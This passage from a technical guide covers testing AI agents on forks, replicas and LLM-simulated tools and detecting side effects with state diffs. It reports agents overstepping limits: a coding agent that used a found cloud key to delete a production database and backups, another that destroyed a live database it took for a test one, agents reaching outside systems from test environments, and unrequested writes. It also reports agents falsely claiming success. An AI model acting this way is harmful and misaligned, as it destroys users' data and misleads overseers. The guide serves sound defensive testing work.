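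Programs that calculate a network's behaviour from a model are much faster. *Astragalus* (2026) mentions a provider whose simulator works out the routes for 2,000 devices within five seconds. A provider can tailor its model to its own network, but a general-purpose model may not cover the features a company uses. Krentsel and colleagues gave 1,500 of Google's live configurations to Batfish, a well-known open-source tool, and it failed to process any of them.

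An agent tested on an emulator that doesn't run the vendor's software may learn commands that the live equipment rejects. *FaulT-Bench* (2026) translated five company networks built on Cisco equipment to run on open-source software, and reports that the commands and access rules don't correspond one to one. Such a copy is partly a replica, so it needs conformance tests.

### Public blockchains

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly. The computers group transactions into blocks and apply the same rules to them, so they all arrive at the same state. Some blockchains also store smart contracts, which are programs that can hold and transfer money. On a public blockchain, anyone can obtain the rules and the state after any past block, and continue from that state on their own computer. A tester therefore has the real function f, the real state S and the real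 configuration c.

*CyberChainBench* (2026) uses such forks to test how well agents can find, demonstrate and repair security flaws in smart contracts. It draws on 541 past incidents, each tied to a particular block. The agent sees the contracts and balances as they were at that block, and its transactions change only the local fork. The blockchain's rules are deterministic, so the tester can return to the same block and repeat the test exactly. Only 76% of the contracts have published source code. The rest are available in compiled form, which is harder to read but runs the same way.

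Even this copy omits everything that other people would have done next, the term e in the earlier equation. It doesn't include transactions still waiting to enter a block, or traders who would have reacted to the agent's transactions. It also omits systems outside the blockchain, so if a contract relies on an outside service for market prices, the fork keeps the last price that the service reported. These gaps matter little for a benchmark about known flaws, but a purchase rehearsed on the fork may succeed there and fail on the live blockchain because another buyer bought first.

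### When agents changed production

A fork protects the live system only if the agent can't also reach that system. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that in April 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) identifies the company as the start-up PocketOS. While working on a routine task, the agent found a key to the company's Amazon cloud account in the code and used it to delete the production database and the backups. The details of the cause are less certain than the deletion itself because Smith's account is a blog post from September.

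In July, Claude Opus 5 destroyed a production database that it had mistaken for the test one. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that backups saved only part of the data, and blames the unrestricted rights that the developer had given the agent. The test database offered little protection because the agent could also open the live one. A login that worked only on the test database would have made the mistake harmless, while a clearer name or a warning in the instructions might have made it less likely.

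Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that agents had reached outside systems from test environments. Testers should therefore check the barriers around a copy as carefully as the copy itself.

### Cutting the copy off

The safest approach is to close every connection before the copy starts and then open only the necessary ones.

1. Create the copy in a separate account and network that allow no outgoing connections.
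2. Replace all copied passwords and keys with ones that work only inside the copy.
3. Disable scheduled jobs and empty the copied message queues.
4. Mask personal data.
5. Start the copy. From inside it, try to reach the live database, the email server and a public website. All three attempts should fail.
6. Open the connections that the test needs, one at a time.

Step 2 is easy to leave incomplete, because a machine snapshot copies passwords stored in files, settings and even memory. Searching for the live system's addresses finds some of these passwords. The company can also block use of the old keys from the copy's network, in case any were missed. No agent should be able to reach the credentials for deleting backups, on the copy or elsewhere.

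In *I trust my coding agents with production secrets now*, Gold (2026) describes coding agents that generally use keys from a vault without seeing their values. With a vault, developers don't need to put keys in the code, where the PocketOS agent reportedly found one, and an agent is less likely to leak a key. But an agent that can use a live key can still change the live system, so for a rehearsal the company should set up a second vault that contains only test keys.

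How much outgoing traffic the tester can block depends on the task. EVMBench, another benchmark for smart-contract security, runs each task in a container with no internet access, according to *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026). Its agent needs only a local Ethereum blockchain. The invoice agent needs the accounting and email services, and blocking them causes errors that wouldn't occur in live use. The tester should redirect requests to these services to a vendor sandbox or a replica, and record any messages that would have left the system. The agent's language model usually runs on its provider's servers, so that connection has to stay open. Running the agent outside the copy, with access only to its tools, keeps the copied programs from using this connection.

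Traffic that seems harmless can also cause trouble. Docker, the software that runs Crescent's containers, automatically gave each one a route to the outside. In one case, an emulated switch used this route to send its logs to ByteDance's live monitoring system, which couldn't distinguish it from a real switch. The logs reported many broken links, and the operators spent a lot of effort discovering that the alarms were false. The team now removes the route and turns off this kind of logging before a container starts.

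Scheduled jobs in a copy are dangerous because they run even if the agent does nothing. When the company starts a copy of its customer database, a job may find follow-up messages that are due and send them to customers a second time. A copied cluster may include a program that points the company's public web addresses at whichever cluster it runs in, which could send customers to the copy. Disabling these jobs prevents this but makes the copy less faithful, because the agent's actions may change what the jobs do. The tester can run the relevant jobs by hand after the agent has finished, with their messages redirected away from customers.

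### Personal data in the copy

A fork of a customer database contains real people's names, addresses and payment histories. Developers, testers and the agent may all be able to read them, and the agent passes what it reads to the company that runs its language model. Masking replaces these details with invented ones.

Masking has to preserve whatever the task depends on. The masking program should replace a customer's name with the same invented name in every table, or the agent won't be able to match invoices with customers. If it changes amounts or dates at random, the 12 duplicate invoices will no longer look like duplicates. Masking may also remove difficulties found in the real data, such as two customers with almost the same name, and the tester then has to add them back.

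If the tester masks records in a copy-on-write branch, the original values may remain in the database's history. Dolt, for example, keeps the full history even of deleted branches, so an agent with enough rights might look up the old records. It is safer to export the masked records to a new database without history, and then branch that database for each run. This requires one full copy, but the tester has to mask the records only once.

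In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a copy as it does to the original. The company may use only the data that the test needs, must keep it secure and must delete it once the test no longer needs it. If a customer has a right to erasure, the company must erase the copied record too. If someone gains unauthorized access to the copy, the company must usually notify the authorities within 72 hours. It also needs a suitable contract with any provider that processes the data on its behalf, which normally includes the provider of the agent's language model. These duties still apply if the company replaces names with codes but can link the codes to people.

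The EU's Court of Justice applied these rules to a test database in 2022. Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, had copied customers' data into a test database after a server fault and never deleted it. About a year and a half later, a hacker got into the database and reported it to the company. The court held that a company may copy customer data for tests and repairs if this is compatible with the purpose it collected the data for, but may not keep the copy longer than the tests and repairs require. A company that forks its customer database for a rehearsal should therefore set a deletion date when it creates the fork, and include the fork's snapshots and backups in the deletion.

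## Simulating a service with a language model

A tool simulator uses a language model to generate a tool's replies, so it needs only a description of the tool. It is the quickest stand-in to set up, and for some tools the only one available, because a sandbox requires the vendor's cooperation, a replica takes a lot of work to build, and a fork requires control of the system. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) simulated 281 tools from the production catalogue of the software company Dialpad. The live tools limited the number of requests, could have changed real customers' data, and often had no separate test environment.

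The approach goes back to ToolEmu, which Ruan, Dong and colleagues presented in 2023 in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*. They used it to look for risky behaviour without giving agents real tools.

### How a tool simulator works

The simplest simulator is a single prompt to a language model. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) used one as a baseline in a study at the Brazilian digital bank Nubank. The prompt contains the tools' descriptions, some example calls, and an instruction to return a realistic result that is consistent with earlier results whenever the same identifiers appear.

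More careful simulators divide the work into steps. Suppose the invoice agent asks to void invoice 1042.

1. The developer's software intercepts the request, so it never reaches the accounting service.
2. Ordinary code checks that the tool exists and that the request has the required arguments, each of the right type.
3. A language model checks conditions that appear only in the tool's written description. In *Gecko*, for instance, it can reject "Apple Inc." where the description asks for a stock ticker such as AAPL.
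4. If the request passes, a model reads the description, the request and a summary of the current state, and writes a reply in the documented format.
5. A model updates the summary, here by marking the invoice as void.
6. The software returns the reply to the agent, which continues as if the service had answered.

Write d for the tool's description and Ŝ for the simulator's estimate of the state. Steps 4 and 5 are then

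Oₜ ~ M(d, rₜ, Ŝₜ₋₁)

Ŝₜ = U(Ŝₜ₋₁, rₜ, Oₜ).

M generates the reply, which may differ each time, and U then updates the estimated records to match it. A real service changes its records first and then returns a reply. If M's reply states that the invoice was voided, the estimate will contain a void invoice even if the real service would have rejected the request. The customer's configuration, c, doesn't appear in either line, so it has no effect unless the tester adds it to the description.

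The simulated replies can still be quite accurate. In *SynthTools*, Castellani, Ye and colleagues (2025) sent 161 calls to simulated versions of 20 tools from the benchmark ACEBench, whose real tools are programs with fixed behaviour. The simulator gave the right result for 151 calls (94%). Most of the mismatches concerned the order of a tool's checks, such as whether it checks the user's login or the arguments first. However, the simulator had the same starting state as the real tools, and a tester simulating a live service would have to collect that state first.

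*Gecko* tested whether simulated replies are good enough for judging an agent's work. A language model read records of finished tasks and decided whether the agent had succeeded. It was somewhat more likely to reject successful runs when the replies were simulated, recognising 91.3% of them, compared with 96.7% when the replies came from real tools. It was no more likely to accept failed runs, recognising 87.5% of them in both cases.

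### Contradictions, invented records and too much success

A simulator that works only from the conversation has to infer the service's current state from it, and can lose track of an earlier change. It might list twelve duplicate invoices at the start of a run and eleven a few calls later. The problem gets worse when one agent delegates work to others. Khedar, Eshita and colleagues (2026), in *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs*, warn that a simulated finance assistant and a simulated disputes assistant can return incompatible facts within five to ten turns if they don't share state.

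Khedar and colleagues at PayPal consider invented records the main failure of simulators that rely on a prompt alone. Suppose an agent checks whether invoice 1042 has a linked payment, and the tester's starting data doesn't mention one. The model may invent a plausible $480 payment in its reply. The agent then decides not to void the invoice, and the model's later replies include the payment as if it were real.

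Their remedy is a separate model that maintains the state and may add a fact only if the tester supplied it at the start or a tool with permission to write created it. This rule is itself an instruction in a prompt, which a model can break, so their claim that it eliminates such errors "by construction" is too strong. Their main evidence is an average score of 9.66 out of 10 for avoiding invented tool results, over 49,331 conversations. But a language model gave the scores, and it judged whether the agent invented anything, so the score may not fall if the simulator makes up a payment and the agent reports it faithfully.

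The rule also makes more work for the tester, who has to supply every record the agent might request. Otherwise the simulator will return "not found" for a record that exists in the live account.

Simulators also let too many requests succeed, because they can reject a request only for reasons given in the description or the state. *Gecko*'s checks caught every call with a missing argument or the wrong type of value. But with three models, they caught only 63% to 71% of the calls whose arguments had the right type but the wrong meaning. The rest would receive a plausible reply. Violations of rules that a customer has added are even harder to catch. If the company requires approval for voids above $5,000 and the tool's description doesn't mention it, a simulated void of an $8,000 invoice will probably succeed.

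Laskar and colleagues' simulator can make calls fail on purpose, so a tester can check whether an agent recovers from errors. But the tester has to choose which calls fail, and may miss one that would fail in the live account.

### Correct replies with incorrect records

A simulator can give a completely correct reply and still record the state incorrectly. To measure how often this happens, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, asked seven models to predict the reply and every change to the stored data for 400 tool calls from 167 small programmed environments. The models received the complete current state and the tool's own code, which is more than a tester of a third-party service would have. Liu and colleagues then ran the code and compared the results with the predictions. The table gives the figures for GLM-5, which had the most accurate replies overall.

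| Changes caused by the call | Reply exactly right | Resulting state exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 100% |
| 1 | 96% | 64% |
| 2 | 92% | 24% |
| 3 | 90% | 28% |
| 4 | 86% | 22% |
| 5 | 90% | 2% |
| 6 | 60% | 4% |
| 7 to 12 | 70% | 28% |

The other models showed a similar decline in the last column. None got the state right in more than 4% of calls with five changes. The recovery in the last row comes mainly from calls that repeat one simple change, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar.

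The measure is strict, since one wrong value makes the whole state count as wrong. Some values, such as the exact time the code ran, were impossible to predict, and these contributed to about a quarter of the failures on calls with three or more changes. The models also answered without extended reasoning, so a simulator that allows it might do better.

Many of the other errors would matter in a rehearsal. When a call should have created a new record and the model got the state wrong, the model usually left the record out. In one example, returning a piece of equipment should have updated four fields and added a log entry, but five of the models omitted the entry.

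These results are compatible with Castellani and colleagues' 94%, because that figure covers only replies. The agent also sees only replies, so it would have no sign that anything was wrong. As with a replica that fails to restore a customer's credits, the run looks correct unless the agent looks up the balance. A tester who searches the simulated records for side effects is checking the model's predictions of them. A vendor sandbox or a well-tested replica is much better for checking side effects.

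### Snowglobe at Nubank

A rough simulation of the service's state may be enough for testers who mainly want to know how an agent talks to customers and which tools it chooses. Nubank uses Snowglobe, a simulator from Guardrails AI, to compare versions of its customer-service agents before any customer uses them.

Snowglobe simulates a service without keeping a database. It first reads the tool definitions and works out how the tools are related. For each conversation, it creates a "seed", which contains a few facts and a plan for how they should change. A seed might describe a customer whose card is late and a delivery record that shows the card as lost. A language model uses the seed to play the customer. When the agent calls a tool, the same model writes the tool's reply.

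This keeps the customer's story and the bank's records consistent with little effort. But real customers are sometimes wrong about their accounts, and one model playing both parts may produce fewer of these disagreements. *CARE*, the system for testing customer-service agents described earlier, uses a separate simulator for each part. Snowglobe's conversations also share no state, so a test can't show when an agent's action for one customer affects another.

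Alcobaça and colleagues checked Snowglobe against four versions of a card-delivery agent, all of which Nubank had already used with customers. They used 4,000 real conversations to set up the simulators and another 4,000 for the comparison, 1,000 from each version. Snowglobe generated 250 conversations for each version. GPT-4.1 mini then applied five pass-or-fail checks to every conversation, such as whether the agent had looked up the delivery data. The table shows the average share of checks that each version failed.

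| Version | Real conversations | Snowglobe | Single-prompt simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

Snowglobe correctly identified the best and worst versions. The single-prompt simulator ranked the best version last, although it ran on a strong model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and had the same kinds of background information as Snowglobe. This suggests that planning the conversations and keeping some state helped Snowglobe rank the versions more accurately.

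The correlation between Snowglobe's scores and the real ones was 0.74, against −0.09 for the single-prompt simulator. With only four versions, 0.74 is weak evidence, though Alcobaça and colleagues call it high. Two unrelated sets of four scores would show a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about 26% of the time.

The simulated customers were also easy to tell from real ones in some ways. They typically wrote 111 words in a whole conversation, compared with 19 for real customers. Seven experts read 50 real and 50 simulated conversations and classified 77 of the 100 correctly. They saw only the dialogue, so their answers don't show how realistic the simulated tool replies were.

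The best evidence for the method comes from two live trials in which Nubank randomly assigned customers to different agents. One trial compared an old agent with a successor that Nubank had used simulation to develop, and that handles more kinds of card request. With the successor, the share of customers who finished without asking for a person was 4.9 percentage points higher, and the net promoter score, a measure of customer satisfaction that runs from −100 to 100, was almost 37 points higher. Because the trial compared two whole agents, we can't tell from it how much of the gain came from simulation.

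For the second trial, the team screened 29 configurations of cheaper open-weight models in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. They chose a version of Qwen3.5, although it had failed a check on looking up information in 35% of simulated conversations, compared with 2% for the model then in use. The team improved the prompt to fix this before customers used the new model. In the trial, the model raised the share of customers served without a person by another 8.8 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction.

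Both trials tested only candidates that had passed the simulation, so it isn't known how many good candidates it rejected. Alcobaça and colleagues also say that the method doesn't test the bank's own systems, lasting changes to records, or side effects. For the invoice agent, such a test could show whether it writes polite reminders and checks for payments before voiding anything, but not how a void affects a customer's balance.

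### OpenAI's simulated coding tools

A simulator has to make up less if it has access to real information. Williams and colleagues tested this in their experiment with Codex, a coding agent that OpenAI's employees use. They randomly sampled roughly 120,000 employee sessions from the traffic for which they had the full state of the code, to see how a new model would behave in the same situations. A language model simulated the tools with the help of four aids.

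- **The original session.** If the new model makes the same call as the old one, the simulator can return the same result, and for a similar call it can adapt the old result. It can also reproduce outages and connection failures from the original session, which matter because unexpected failures often lead models to misbehave. This aid becomes less useful as the new model departs from the old one's path.
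- **The matching code in a container.** The simulator has the files as they stood at the time, including ones that nobody had yet added to the project's history. If a command needs nothing outside the container, the simulator can run it and return the actual result.
- **A store of past calls and responses.** These come from other sessions and show what a given tool's replies normally look like.
- **Read-only network access.** The simulator can look up information in live services but can't change anything there.

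To test realism, Williams and colleagues gave a judging model pairs of sessions with the same beginning. One had its real ending, and the other had an ending produced by a newer model working with simulated tools. The judge had to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time without the four aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. Each aid seemed to help by itself, and combining them helped more.

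This is an impressive result for sessions that can involve hundreds of tool calls. But much of the improvement came from using recorded results and real execution instead of having the simulator invent results. It is good evidence of what a well-equipped simulator can do with code the tester has, but much weaker evidence of what a simulator can do with only a description of an accounting service.

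A reply can also look real and still be incorrect. The judge compared endings for plausibility and had no record of what the live systems would have returned to the new model. For example, "Invoice 1042 is now void" looks real even if a payment in progress would have blocked the void. The judge and the simulator both used GPT-5.4, so they may share blind spots. The team had also improved the instructions for both over eight rounds. A different judge might detect signs of simulation that this one missed.

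Williams and colleagues have some evidence that the simulator does more than look realistic. When they ran GPT-5.4 again in the simulated environment, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in its real sessions. This supports using the simulator to estimate overall rates of misbehavior, but not to predict what will happen in a single session.

The company with the invoice agent could use most of these aids. Logs of earlier runs can supply past responses, and a fork of the customer database can replace the container. With a read-only key to the accounting service, the simulator can check whether a real invoice has a payment in progress before replying to a request to void it. But the live service will still show the invoice as overdue after a simulated void, so the simulator has to keep a list of simulated changes and apply them to everything it reads from the service.

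### Predicting which fields will change

A tester can ask a model to predict the effects of one action before the agent takes it, instead of simulating a whole run. Nair and colleagues built CascadeBench to measure how well models do this. They created fictional business databases on a live ServiceNow instance, so that models couldn't rely on remembered details of real ones. In each example, a single action triggers three to seven business rules. They carried out the action and read the actual changes from the audit log, a method they took from *World of Workflows*.

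The score is intersection over union, the number of changes that appear in both the prediction and the log, divided by the number that appear in either. If P is the set of predicted changes and A the set of actual ones,

IoU = |P ∩ A| / |P ∪ A|.

Suppose that voiding an invoice really causes four changes, and a model predicts three.

| Field | Actual new value | Predicted new value |
|---|---|---|
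| Invoice status | Void | Void |
| Customer's credit | $50 | $40 |
| Usage record's invoice number | Empty | No change predicted |
| Date of last contact | Today | No change predicted |
| Invoice due date | No change | Empty |

If only the field must match, the prediction and the log share two changes, the status and the credit. Together they contain five different fields, so the score is 2/5, or 40%. If the value must also match, they share only the status. The two credit values then count as separate changes, which raises the total to six, so the score is 1/6, or about 17%.

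Nair and colleagues tested models in three ways on the stricter measure. In one test, the model received the database's structure and records but no rules. In another, it received all the relevant rules. In the third, the model was a "discovery agent" that started without the rules but could look up rules and records in the ServiceNow instance for up to 15 rounds before making its prediction.

| Model | No rules | Discovery agent | All relevant rules supplied |
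|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.8 | 32.1 | 41.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.4 | 31.2 | 41.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.9 | 32.0 | 40.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.3 | 29.7 | 38.2 |

The score is lower than the share of changes a model predicts correctly. If a model predicts as many changes as really occur and gets a share x of them right, its score is x/(2 − x), so a score of 40 corresponds to about 57% of the changes and a score of 10 to about 18%. Access to the rules therefore roughly triples the number of correct predictions, and discovery agents achieve about 70% of the possible improvement in the score. Newer models may do better, but even a stronger model has no way to derive a rule it can't see.

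Even when given every rule, models missed effects that would matter a great deal to a company. In one example, marking a supplier's invoice as fully matched to its order triggers six rules and changes 44 fields. The model predicted 22 changes, 15 of them correctly. It followed the first two rules well but missed most of the later rules' effects, including the creation of a payment record. A tester who relied on this prediction would not have known that the action prepares a payment. The model also tended to predict a change to one record where a rule changed several.

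### Three levels of difficulty

Nair and colleagues call the three kinds of effect described earlier for configurable business systems "tiers", and they also scored each tier separately. The table gives the range of scores for the same four models on 37 examples.

| Tier | No rules | Discovery agent | All relevant rules supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: database structure | 56–58 | 63–66 | 63–68 |
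| 2: chains of rules | 0–4 | 62–65 | 64–69 |
| 3: conflicting rules | 0 | 47–55 | 56–60 |

These scores leave out dates and record identifiers. They can be compared between columns but not directly between rows, because tiers 1 and 2 require only the field to match, while tier 3 also requires the value to match. A model without the rules can predict only the simplest effects. A discovery agent does almost as well on chains of rules as a model that receives all the rules, but tier 3 remains harder for the agent. The examples include only conflicts that are visible in the audit log, and they don't test effects that depend on timing, such as two rules running at the same moment.

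### Trained predictors and discovery agents

Another approach is to train a model on past actions and their effects to learn how a system behaves. Nair and colleagues recorded 27,243 actions in 64 invented companies and used them to train three open-weight models. On tests that resembled the training data, two of the models scored 82 and 92. On CascadeBench, which has different tables and rules, both scored about 41, even when given the relevant rules. The third, a version of Qwen3.5, scored 51 there, the highest of any model. Without the rules, all three scored between 10 and 12.

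Training therefore taught the models a lot about the companies in the data but much less about working out the effects of unfamiliar rules. A company could train a predictor on its own records, but an administrator can change a rule in a minute, and the predictor would then be wrong until somebody retrained it. A discovery agent avoids this problem because it reads the current rule each time.

A discovery agent needs a capable model. The trained models scored 29, 22 and 12 in that role, partly because models of their size often handle the lookups badly. A company that can run only small models may get better results by training one and pasting the relevant rules into its prompt.

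Predictions also become less reliable over a sequence of actions, because each one builds on the last. On *World of Workflows*, Claude Opus 4.6's score as a discovery agent fell from 45 when it predicted one action ahead to 20 for five. Without lookups, it fell from 40 to 11. The invoice agent makes 40 writes, so a prediction for the whole job would be of little use. It is better to predict the effects of each write just before the agent makes it, using the current records. An unexpected change in the prediction is a good reason to stop and check, but a prediction without one doesn't show that the write is safe.

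A discovery agent only reads, so the company can safely give it a read-only key to a live account. The key must cover the business rules as well as the records, and many companies restrict access to the rules. An administrator can grant that access in the company's own customer database. In the rented accounting service, the agent can read the rules the company has set up, if the vendor makes them available, but not the vendor's own code. For example, it could find a rule that requires a reason code for every void, but it would have to learn from the documentation that a void restores the customer's credits.

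## Comparing states to find side effects

A model can predict side effects only from the rules it can read. On a copy of the service, the tester can instead take a snapshot, let the agent act, take a second snapshot, and list every difference between the two. This list, called the state diff, includes changes that did not appear in any reply, as long as the snapshots cover the records that changed.

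### Added, deleted and modified records

The definition that Pysklo and colleagues use in *Agent-Diff* treats each table of a service as a set of records. Every record has a key, an identifier that stays the same when its other fields change. If T₀ is a table before the run and T₁ the same table afterwards, the diff consists of three sets:

added = {x′ in T₁ : no record in T₀ has the key of x′}

deleted = {x in T₀ : no record in T₁ has the key of x}

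modified = {(x, x′) : x in T₀, x′ in T₁, key(x) = key(x′), x ≠ x′}

Pysklo and colleagues write the first two as plain set differences, T₁ \ T₀ and T₀ \ T₁. Taken literally, these would also contain every modified record, because its new version exists only in T₁ and its old version only in T₀. Comparing keys, as above, avoids also listing each modification as an addition and a deletion.

When the invoice agent voids invoice 1042 and sends a reminder, the void modifies one record in the invoice table, and the reminder adds one record to the table of sent messages.

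Comparing two snapshots shows only net changes. If the agent changes a customer's address and then changes it back, the diff is empty, even if an automatic letter went to the wrong address in between. A log of every write would show both changes. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes EffectMatch, which compares an agent's effects with a list approved in advance. It can use either net differences or a record of each write, and the two can give different results for the same run. A tester who has an audit log should therefore keep it alongside the snapshots.

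### The closed-world rule

To turn a diff into a test, the tester writes down which changes should occur. In *Agent-Diff*, each expectation, called an assertion, specifies a type of change, a table, conditions on the fields and the number of records that should match. For example, an assertion for the invoice agent might require that one record in the invoices table was modified, with number 1042 and status "void".

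The tester also lists fields to ignore, such as the time of a record's last update. Every change in the diff must then either match an assertion or involve only ignored fields. This is the closed-world rule, and a single unexplained change makes the run fail. Pysklo and colleagues score each task as

score = clean × (number of assertions that hold),

where clean is 1 if the diff contains no unexplained change and 0 otherwise. Suppose the invoice job has 40 assertions, one for each void and reminder. An agent that completes everything except one reminder scores 39 out of 40, though it doesn't pass. An agent that completes all 40 and also deletes a customer's contact details scores 0.

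An agent that does nothing also scores 0, so the score doesn't distinguish harm from inactivity. In *ClawsBench*, Li and colleagues instead score safety tasks from −1 to 1. Inaction earns 0, and an irreversible harmful action, such as forwarding confidential data, earns a negative score. This scale suits a rehearsal better, because a company would usually rather have an agent fail to send a reminder than delete a customer record.

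The rule is only as strict as its assertions. The assertion "one added message that contains the word 'overdue'" would pass even if the reminder went to the wrong customer, so an assertion about a reminder should specify the recipient, the invoice number and the amount.

### Goal checks and call sequences

A simpler test checks only whether the agent reached its goal, here 12 void invoices and 28 reminders. Another test compares the agent's calls with a prepared sequence. The table shows the results these tests and a state diff would give for four runs of the invoice agent.

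| What happens in the run | Exact call sequence | Goal only | State diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent looks up an invoice twice before voiding it | Fail (wrongly) | Pass | Pass |
| The agent finishes the job and also deletes a contact | Fail | Pass (wrongly) | Fail |
| The agent makes only the expected calls, but a hidden rule puts an account on hold | Pass (wrongly) | Pass (wrongly) | Fail |
| The agent changes an address and changes it back | Fail | Pass (wrongly) | Pass (wrongly) |

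Experiments have produced the first three kinds of error. Zhang and colleagues repeated one write in each of 36 runs of business tasks, and 27 still ended in the approved state. A test that required the original sequence would have rejected all 36. In another experiment, they added a reminder that nobody had requested. All 12 runs passed the benchmark's own goal checks but failed a comparison of approved and actual changes.

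The researchers also built 38 pairs of cases in which the request and all the information available beforehand were identical, but one case had a hidden harmful effect. GPT-5.6 Sol had to approve or withhold each request in advance, so it could only treat both cases in a pair alike. It withheld both requests in 30 of the 38 pairs, blocking 30 harmful actions and 30 harmless ones. Comparing the results afterwards distinguished the harmful case from the harmless one in every pair. Because the researchers created these faults themselves, the experiments show what each check can detect but provide little evidence of how often such faults occur in ordinary work.

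*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a better idea of how often agents do more than their users asked. The study gave 11 models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, with a list of permitted writes for each task. Among runs that satisfied the goal, 12.8% included a write outside the list. That figure is partly inflated by 45 ambiguous requests, which had no goal to satisfy and where the right response was to ask a question. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized write, which a company that checked only goals would miss. The tasks contained deliberate traps, so the rate in ordinary office work could well be lower.

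τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, requires the whole final database to be identical to the correct one, so an extra write causes a failure (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024, *τ-bench*). It is therefore stricter than Pysklo and colleagues suggest when they contrast it with their own work and write that it checks only the target state, not unrelated changes. The real difference is that τ-bench is less flexible, because comparing against one correct database works only if each task has exactly one acceptable outcome. Yao and colleagues rewrote their instructions until every task met that condition, and ran each retail task more than 40 times to find remaining ambiguities.

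Comparing final states does not show whether the agent behaved properly along the way. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can process a return correctly without asking the customer to confirm it, which breaks the shop's policy but leaves the database in the correct state. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) adds that final states do not measure efficiency or the quality of the conversation. If the company requires the agent to check for a payment before each void, the tester has to look for that check in the record of calls.

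### What Agent-Diff measured

Pysklo and colleagues applied the closed-world rule to 224 tasks on replicas of four services: Slack (59 tasks), Google Calendar (60), Linear (57) and Box (48). Tasks need about five API requests on average and at most 24. In one task, the agent must find two copies of a file about Argentina's economic crisis, delete the misplaced one, read the other and add a tag if it mentions Argentina. If the agent deletes the wrong copy, the diff shows it.

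Agents wrote their own commands and had up to 40 turns or eight minutes. Each run started from an identical database. Nine models attempted every task three times with no documentation, three times with the relevant documentation and three times with documentation for all four services. The table gives the results without documentation.

| Model | Tasks passed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76% | 88.1 |
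| Devstral 2512 | 74% | 86.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67% | 73.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 65% | 79.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 64% | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60% | 68.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 52% | 74.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 49.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 29% | 38.0 |

The score gives partial credit and more weight to tasks with more assertions. Small differences in the score deserve little trust. Each overall score should be a weighted average of the scores for the four services, with the same weights for every model, but no set of weights reproduces the overall scores of both Qwen3 and Grok. The pass rates are easier to interpret, and relevant documentation raised them by seven percentage points on average.

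The experiment also shows why a tester shouldn't rely on the agent's own report. A language model reviewed 3,955 of the runs and found invented information, a category that includes false claims of success, in 37% of them.

These models are no longer current, and several were small or cheap even when Pysklo and colleagues tested them. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Their checks also reject missing, wrong and extra changes. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts, GPT-6 Astra in 58.3% and Kimi K3 in 57.4%. State-based tests therefore remained hard for much stronger models, but these rates don't show whether models have improved, because the two benchmarks have different tasks.

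Opus 5 succeeded in all 20 attempts on 47.5% of tasks, and Kimi K3 did so on only 17.6%. Because an agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on another, each repetition of a rehearsal needs its own diff.

### Generated values and ignore lists

Some differences between snapshots, such as new identifiers and update times, are irrelevant. When Nair and colleagues built CascadeBench, they removed identifiers, timestamps and bookkeeping fields before comparing predicted changes with real ones.

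Ignoring a field hides any damage to it, as it does in a conformance test. Pysklo and colleagues had a language model propose the fields to ignore for each task, and people then reviewed the tasks. Their rule ignores only individual fields, so an unexpected new invoice still fails the run even if its timestamp is ignored. But a field that is safe to ignore in one table may be important in another. For example, "modified by" is bookkeeping on an invoice, but on an approval it may be the only evidence that the agent approved its own request.

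Checking a generated value loosely is safer than ignoring it. The tester can require an update time to fall between the start and end of the run, and a new identifier to be unique and in the right format. The tester can also match new records by their content, as Zhang and colleagues do for items that an agent adds to a shopping cart. They match the items by their business details, let new identifiers differ, and require existing ones to stay the same. They also count the items so that they don't miss an accidental second copy.

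### When to take the second snapshot

The diff doesn't include effects that occur after the second snapshot. Some databases postpone certain rules until the end of a transaction, a group of writes that the database saves together. EffectMatch forces these rules to run before it compares the snapshots. The effects of timers and nightly jobs are harder to catch, since these may run hours or days later.

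To catch delayed side effects, the tester can first wait until the copy's queues are empty. If the copy's clock is adjustable, the tester can then move it past the next due date or nightly job and take another snapshot. Otherwise, the tester should include queues and scheduled jobs in the snapshots. A job scheduled to email a customer on Friday then appears as an added record in Monday's snapshot, and the tester can read it before the email is sent.

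Testers should wait for any workflows triggered by loading the test data to finish before taking the first snapshot. Loading forty invoices into a test account, for example, can start workflows, and if these finish during the run, their effects look like the agent's.

### An idle copy as a control

The longer testers wait before comparing states, the more changes they see that the agent didn't cause. For example, invoices become overdue, exchange rates update and reports appear. A list of known background jobs would explain some of these changes, but testers rarely know every job in someone else's software.

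A control run solves most of this problem. The tester starts two copies from the same snapshot, with the same clock setting, and lets the agent act on only one of them. Both run for the same length of time. Changes that appear in both copies probably don't come from the agent. If D is the agent copy's diff, N the idle copy's diff and E the set of expected changes, the tester has to investigate

D \ (E ∪ N),

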